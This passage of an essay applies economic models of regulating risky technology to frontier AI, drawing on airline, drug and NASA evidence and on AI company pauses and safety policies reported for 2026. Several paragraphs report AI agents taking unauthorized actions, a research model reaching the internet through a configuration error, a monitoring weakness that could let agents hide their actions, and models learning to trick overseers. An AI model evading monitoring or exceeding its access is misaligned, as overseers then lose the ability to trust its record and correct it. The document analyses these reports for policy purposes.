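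Some of the improvement after an airline's own accident could be chance, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. But that would not explain why airlines also improved after accidents at other airlines. The pattern is consistent with the experiments, but the study measured safety records, not what managers believed. An airline that ignored an unremarkable incident may have judged, perhaps correctly, that it had little to learn from it. The models also predict that airlines take more risk after quiet years, which the study doesn't show.

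Studies of doctors give a closer view of how people respond to bad news. Warfarin, a blood thinner, prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause serious bleeding. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (2006), Choudhry and colleagues used Ontario health records to identify 530 doctors who had a patient with such a bleed. They compared how each doctor treated similar patients in the 90 days before and after the bleed. The odds of prescribing warfarin were 21 percent lower afterwards, although the margin of error ran from almost no change to a fall of 38 percent.

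A single bleed should hardly change a doctor's view of warfarin. If earlier studies had found 100 bleeds in 5,000 patients, one more case would leave the estimate at about 2 percent. A doctor might still reasonably learn something about how well their own clinic monitors patients. But Choudhry and colleagues found no significant change in prescribing after a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke, even though that is also evidence about whether to prescribe it. Doctors seem to have reacted more strongly to harm they might have caused than to harm they might have prevented. This could be a bias, or they could dislike the first kind of harm more, and we can't tell which from prescription records.

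In both fields, accidents led to only partial changes in behavior, whereas the simplest models predict an abrupt and permanent stop. This doesn't contradict the models, because neither an air crash nor a bleed proves that flying or warfarin is too dangerous to continue.

*Modeling risk perception for mars rover supervisory control* studies a real rover, NASA's Curiosity, and compares how its operators worked before and after they discovered damage to its wheels. It identifies four features of their work that respond to changes in perceived risk, including how far they drove and how often they used autonomous driving. But the study has no comparison group because it covers only one rover, and the rover's terrain and scientific goals changed too.

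### When nobody records the bad news

An organization can respond to a near miss only if someone recognizes it. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) describes research by Peter Madsen on two decades of anomalies during unmanned NASA flights. NASA was less likely to report near misses when its safety climate was weak, and reporting improved when the agency put safety ahead of its other goals.

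This affects how strongly a clean record suggests safety. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, a firm that had heard no bad news by level 6 could be 99.4 percent sure that the technology was safe. If it notices only half of the bad news, it should be only 97.6 percent sure, which makes the remaining chance of danger more than four times as large. A firm that doesn't know how much bad news it misses will be overconfident about safety.

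Successful missions can hide problems because they may not be examined closely. According to Harvard Business Review's *Management Lessons from Mars*, NASA did no detailed reviews of its successes, so it might have made as many mistakes on the celebrated 1997 Pathfinder mission as on the Polar Lander, which failed in 1999, without finding them.

### The Challenger inquiry

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. That June, a presidential commission led by William Rogers reported that hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets because the rubber O-rings that sealed the joint had failed in the cold.

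Engineers had first seen hot gas erode an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. NASA kept flying, increasing the number of flights a year from two in 1981 to nine in 1985 and planning to reach 24 by 1990. It had always planned to fly more often, so the increase doesn't prove that it was growing more confident. But the commission concluded that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had accepted a rising risk apparently because they "got away with it last time".

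The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, described in an appendix how officials had taken a warning as reassurance. On one flight, gas had burned the ring to a third of the depth at which the seal would fail. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the ring was not supposed to erode at all, so erosion showed that nobody understood the joint.

He also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The 24 earlier flights could not have justified the managers' figure. Even if the engineers were right, all 24 flights had a 79 percent chance of succeeding, so the record should have raised the odds in favour of the managers' estimate by only about 27 percent.

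People also overlooked information from the earlier flights. The night before the launch, the discussion of temperature focused on flights with damaged O-rings, and those flights showed no clear pattern. The commission also considered the flights without damage. O-rings had shown heat damage on all four flights at joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. Challenger's joint was at about 28°F at launch.

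Besides what looks like bias or poor analysis, the commission found a conflict of interest. Thiokol's engineers had advised against the launch, but their managers overruled them after pressure from NASA. The commission concluded that the managers did so to accommodate a major customer. The commission's report is not enough to fully determine whether the managers believed the launch was safe enough or accepted a risk that the astronauts would not have.

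After the accident, NASA launched no shuttle for 32 months while it redesigned the joint. This fits the prediction of a sharp stop, but a single case is weak evidence for the other predictions. Investigators examine organizations that had a disaster, but seldom those that took similar risks and were lucky, or those that saw the same warnings and stopped.

### What nobody has tested

None of these studies tests the regulatory models directly. A direct test would have to track a firm's estimate of the danger as evidence came in, record how much risk the firm took, and compare that with what a regulator would have chosen given the same evidence. The studies of airlines and doctors report decisions or results without measuring beliefs. Only the experiments measure both beliefs and decisions, and they don't include a regulator. The studies therefore offer no direct evidence for or against the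 prediction that the gap between the firm's choice and the regulator's widens with a clean record.

A laboratory test seems feasible. One participant could develop an imaginary technology while another, who bore more of the losses, set the rules. The experimenter would know the true probabilities and could measure both participants' risk aversion beforehand with bets on coin tosses, then ask about their beliefs after each step. This would separate justified optimism from bias much better than an accident inquiry can, though the stakes would be far smaller than in a real disaster.

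### Why the cause matters for policy

The distinction matters because better information can correct a firm's false belief but doesn't change what the firm wants. Suppose three drug companies have each treated 1,000 patients and want to go on to 10,000. As before, a company continues if it is at least 71 percent sure its drug is safe, while the regulator would require 83 percent.

| Company | Belief the evidence supports | Belief the company holds | What the company does once it reads the evidence correctly |
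|---|---|---|---|
| Biased only | 60% | 80% | Stops |
| Unbiased | 75% | 75% | Continues |
| Biased, with a different preference | 75% | 90% | Continues |

The regulator would want all three companies to stop. Independent analysis or better reporting of near misses would be enough to stop the first. These measures would make no difference to the second, and the third would become less confident but still carry on. To stop those two, the regulator needs a limit, a charge or liability.

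The kind of information also matters. Participants in the rover experiments already had the failure data, and many in the near-miss group still drove on. Work by Tinsley and colleagues suggests that a regulator should make firms examine how a near miss could have become a disaster, instead of just sending them the statistics again.

A hard limit keeps its guarantee if firms err only towards optimism. If such a firm stops early even though it overestimates the technology's safety, a regulator with the correct belief has even more reason to stop. The guarantee can fail if firms overreact to accidents, as the doctors may have done. Suppose a drug company sees one alarming case at 100 patients and lowers its belief that the drug is safe to 50 percent, although the evidence still supports 78 percent. The company stops, but the regulator would have continued to 1,000 patients and expected to gain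 another 1.8. Accurate information might correct the company's mistake, but a limit can't.

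## What do the models imply for frontier AI?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems, has the main features of the technology in Koh and Sanguanmoo's models. A few companies develop it, they usually know more about it than governments do, and they could not pay for the worst harm it might cause. But the models don't specify what a "level" of AI is or what would count as bad news, and a regulator has to decide both before it can set a limit.

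### Which quantity to limit

The level could be the computing power that goes into training a system, what the system can do, or how widely people use it.

Computing power is the easiest to limit in advance, because a company knows roughly how much a training run will need before it starts. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. If the amount needed fell to a third each year, then after two years a limit set at today's frontier would allow a system that would take nine times as much computing power to train today. The regulator would have to cut the limit to a ninth to keep capability at today's level.

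Capability is more closely tied to harm than computing power is. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, create AI above a specified capability. However, a company learns what a system can do only by training and testing it, so the system may exceed the limit before anyone can measure its capability. A regulator could combine the two measures by capping the computing power of each training run and using the test results to set the next cap.

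Breadth of use is the easiest to reduce again, but a cap on customers doesn't affect how a company uses a system internally. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes more than 80 percent of the code that goes into the company's own systems, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on Freedom Bunker, a site that collects news and commentary. A cap on customers also would not have stopped one of OpenAI's research models from gaining limited access to the internet through a configuration error in September, an incident reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

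Anthropic announced restrictions on all of these quantities on November 30, 2026. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

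### Can the level fall?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, but if somebody steals the model's weights, the company cannot switch off the copies. Irreversibility therefore depends partly on security, and Anthropic gave better protection of the weights as one reason for its delay. If the chance of theft were 10 percent each year, the company would have a 27 percent chance of losing the option to withdraw the model within three years.

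Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove what it has helped to make, including code and later models. Other companies may soon reach the same capability. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading US companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. If he is right, a capability that one company withdrew would probably be available from another within a year.

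Models in which the level can't fall therefore seem to fit industry-wide capability better than they fit any single product. Models with testing and withdrawal may be more accurate for one company's chatbot.

### Who learns first?

AI companies generally learn about safety problems first because they run the systems and keep the records. OpenAI was reviewing unauthorized activity by its AI agents after a serious incident in July, and by late October it had notified more than 100 organizations of such activity. Many of them presumably knew only because OpenAI told them.

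The models go further and assume that the firm sees everything the regulator sees. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The assumption still holds once outsiders share their findings with the firm. But if agents can escape monitoring, the firm should treat a record without bad news as weaker evidence of safety.

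Concealment might become easier as AI improves. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes warnings from industry employees that the newest models are developing the ability to trick the people overseeing them. The models so far had no danger that became better at hiding. Suppose a dangerous system produces bad news at a rate of 0.5 per level at the start, but the rate at level l is only

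0.5 · e^(−l/2).

Over all levels, this adds up to 1, so a fraction e^(−1), or 37 percent, of dangerous systems never show any sign of danger. A company that starts out 90 percent sure that its system is safe can therefore never become more than 96.1 percent sure just by seeing no sign of danger. If it wrongly assumes a constant rate of 0.5, it will be 99.4 percent sure by level 6, when it should be 95.9 percent sure, and so will underestimate the probability of danger by a factor of about seven.

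### What counts as bad news?

Bad news about AI can be an accident or a test showing that a system has a dangerous ability. OpenAI paused a training run in August after both kinds. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company had preliminary evidence that its next model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

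A finding like this changes the payoffs rather than the belief, so it isn't quite bad news in the models' sense. A model that is good at finding software flaws is more valuable to defenders but also more dangerous in the hands of attackers. In the example with proportional gains and losses, the firm had to be 90 percent sure of safety because the gain was 1 and the loss was 9. If a new ability doubles the gain and quadruples the loss, the firm must be 36/38, or about 95 percent, sure. A company that was 93 percent sure should now stop, even though it has no new reason to doubt the system's safety.

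### Do the pauses of 2026 fit the models?

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. This fits learning by use, because a small run can reveal some problems before a larger one makes them more serious.

After the September incident, OpenAI paused again and resumed on October 1, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In the simplest bad-news model, a firm that receives bad news stops forever. But a short pause can also be rational if the news is inconclusive and the firm can fix the problem.

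Suppose a company must be at least 90 percent sure that its system is safe to continue, and is 97 percent sure. It then has an incident that is five times as likely with a dangerous system as with a safe one. Its confidence falls to 87 percent, so it stops. If its repairs would make half of all dangerous systems safe, its confidence rises to 93 percent and it resumes. A regulator that required 95 percent confidence would want the pause to continue. So would a regulator that required only 90 percent but couldn't check the repairs, because its own confidence would still be 87 percent.

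Checking repairs is difficult. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness they had found that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

Anthropic's delay in November fits the bad-news models less well, because Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused it. The delay is closer to the reasoning behind a speed limit, in which a firm may wait because it expects to learn something or make the technology safer. It also has a purpose beyond waiting for evidence, because Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

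The company may also gain from being seen as careful. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of a lasting benefit. Scientific American reports that skeptics see Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI as a possible business strategy. In the models, a firm that holds back gives up gains, so covering this case would require adding a term for reputation.

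The pauses show that companies sometimes stop without being ordered to. But each company chose when its pause began and how long it lasted, so we can't tell from the pauses whether companies stop when a regulator would make them stop.

### When a company can cancel its own limit

Anthropic used to have something like a hard limit of its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required, with a commitment to pause if the safeguards weren't ready (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The new policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a voluntary framework, relies more on published plans and risk reports.

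Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic*. The company also cited the lack of progress on federal safety rules. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under the new policy, the company wouldn't stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released one at least as good.

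People disagree about how firm the old commitment was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. One commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

OpenAI's policy has had a similar exception since April 2025. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025) reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to first confirm that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

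These exceptions closely match Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of a race, in which the harm depends only on how far the leading firm has gone. Suppose the leader is at level 8, another firm is at level 5, and each level is worth 1 to a firm if the technology is safe. By catching up, the second firm gains 3 if the technology is safe and adds no harm if it is dangerous, so it should catch up however doubtful it is about safety.

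That conclusion depends on the harm being shared. If every company uses similar methods and those methods are unsafe, the second company to reach a capability may add little danger. But the companies may make separate mistakes. Suppose each of four companies has an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of its system. The chance that at least one of them does is 34 percent. If one company stops, the chance falls to 27 percent, even if that company was behind the others. A competitor's release is therefore a weaker excuse for releasing a system than the race model suggests.

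### The most confident company sets the pace

In the race model, all companies learn the same things, and the one with the most to gain decides how far the industry goes. In practice, companies also run separate tests and may reach different conclusions. Suppose a dangerous system has a 20 percent chance of passing one company's tests. If five companies test similar systems independently and each continues after a clean result, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67 percent. If they shared their results and all stopped if any test raised an alarm, the chance would be 0.03 percent (0.2⁵). The real benefit of sharing would be smaller, because different companies' tests often miss the same things.

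Limiting only one company wouldn't solve this problem. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was holding back its next training run. If a regulator limits every company in a country, the companies may still move work abroad or fall behind foreign rivals. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) argues that regulators should expect companies to get around the rules or provoke a backlash against them, and should plan both to prevent the risk and to live with some of it.

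### A waiting period as a speed limit

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. He aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Anthropic's own version of the wait lasts 14 days and exempts safety work.

If a company takes d days to develop a new generation and then waits w days, it can complete at most

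365 / (d + w)

generations a year. The table assumes that all development stops during the wait.

| Days to develop a generation | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait makes little difference when a new generation arrives every four months, but it matters much more if AI speeds up its own development. Even if development took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. Waits would slow development less than the table shows because people and older models could keep working during them.

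A waiting period differs from the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, because a company can still make each generation a larger step. A waiting period helps only if somebody learns something or improves the safeguards in the meantime. If nobody tests the new model during the 14 days, the wait delays the benefits without adding to what society knows.

### What existing rules limit

A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting where companies can test a new product under a regulator's supervision. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their hard limit to these sandboxes. They report that financial regulators in over 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of sandbox by 2020, and that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI.

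The comparison works better for finance than for frontier AI. A new bank usually needs a licence to operate outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's boundary limits what it can do. AI companies can generally train a large model without a licence and without joining a sandbox. A regulator may learn a good deal from an AI sandbox, but the sandbox doesn't limit companies that stay outside it.

The AI Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers may exceed this threshold, but they then have extra safety duties. The European Commission can evaluate a model and demand that the developer restrict or withdraw it in Europe.

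thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act wrote into law the idea that developers should have safety frameworks. Companies still write these frameworks themselves. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several large companies signed in September, is voluntary.

| Rule or proposal | Is it binding? | What it limits | Does the limit move with the regulator's own evidence? |
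|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | Only on companies that join | Tests inside the sandbox | Possibly, but only inside |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Yes | Availability in Europe | Case by case |
| California and New York laws | Yes | No set level or speed | No |
| White House accord | No | No set level or speed | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Use of new models to develop others | No, the company decides |
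| Amodei's proposed law | It would be | Release, development and use of new models to develop others | Partly |
| Casar and Sanders's bill | It would be | "Superintelligent" AI | No |

None of the existing rules sets a binding limit in advance and then adjusts it as the regulator's evidence changes. The Commission's powers come closest, but the Commission uses them in response to one model at a time, and they don't directly stop a company from training that model elsewhere.

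Amodei's proposal would come closer still. Common Dreams reports that it includes independent tests, government authority to block unsafe models and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they go further. According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could also extend the waiting period. Whether this would be an adaptive limit depends on who decides if a company has met the thresholds. If the company decided, the limit would move with the company's own evidence, which the models imply regulators should avoid.

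Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, which would be a hard limit. It makes most sense if people can learn nothing from systems below the limit about those above it. But if researchers later found a reliable way to control such systems, the regulator would want to raise the limit, so a permanent ban would fail Koh and Sanguanmoo's test of whether the regulator would keep to its rule.

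Congress has not passed either proposal. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that their chances may improve under the new Democratic-majority Congress, although President Trump could veto a law.

### What evaluators could add

The regulator's expertise matters in the models because the regulator can adjust an adaptive limit only in response to evidence it has and understands. In the drug example, a limit of 1,000 patients lowered the regulator's expected payoff from 17.2 to 12.4 if the company learned the truth after 100 patients. If evaluators passed the same results to the regulator, it could raise the limit for safe drugs and recover the whole loss of 4.8. If evaluators could pass on the results only half the time, it would recover 2.4.

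The evaluators also have to be reliable. Suppose the company has learned nothing, but an evaluator always reports that the drug is safe. A regulator that trusted the report would raise the limit to 10,000 patients, and its true expected payoff would be 7.2, compared with 8.4 without the evaluator.

Punto Informatico reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to employees' at Anthropic since mid-October. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law requiring such embedded evaluators at every frontier company. These evaluators could see failed tests and near misses that never appear in a published report, and check whether a repair worked.

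Embedded evaluators do not automatically inform the regulator, though. The company can end a voluntary arrangement, and the evaluators' findings must reach a public authority before they can affect a legal limit. A public institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could collect and compare evidence from several companies, and share a warning from one with the others without revealing trade secrets. But it would need enough specialists to understand evidence that even the companies find hard to interpret.

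Tests could even do harm if the regulator can't act on the results. In an earlier example, a hesitant firm went ahead after a clean result from a test that caught only 44 percent of dangerous technologies, and the regulator was worse off than with no test. A law that required weak tests but set no limit could have the same effect on a company unsure whether to take the next step. Frontier companies mostly go ahead anyway, and when they do, even a weak test would probably help.

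### The case against binding limits

In the June 2026 version of *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo think in hindsight that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. This is a fair point against a fixed limit in 2023. But it relies on a clean record, which is weak evidence about dangers that appear only at higher levels, and they wrote it before the incidents of the summer.

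The regulator might also make serious mistakes. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI company Argil, called the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker. He also argued that large companies with many lawyers would shape the rules to keep competitors out. The models leave this out because their regulator always pursues society's interests. If companies could persuade the regulator to adopt their belief, the adaptive limit would rise with their confidence and lose most of its value. A limit based on published test results would be harder to influence this way, though companies could still try to influence the choice of tests.

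Foreign competition limits how long a country can usefully wait. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If US companies are six months ahead and foreign rivals don't slow down, a 90-day wait for each generation would use up the lead after two generations, and a 60-day wait would use it up after three. A 12-month lead would last twice as many generations. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because rivals that copy US models would slow down too. A regulator could still use the time to improve security and test the next models, but without an international agreement it couldn't assume that the waits would delay the technology itself for much longer than the lead lasts.

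Delay also has a downside if AI is safe, because a limit would postpone some of the large benefits that Amodei expects for medicine and science. Some researchers see little reason to accept that delay. Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American, expects continued progress rather than a sudden change and doesn't see the cause for concern. A regulator that agreed with him would start out confident that AI is safe and should set a high limit, perhaps one that no company would reach for years. The regulator can't use the models to determine whether he is right. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to decide where to set the limit, who sets it and how to enforce it.
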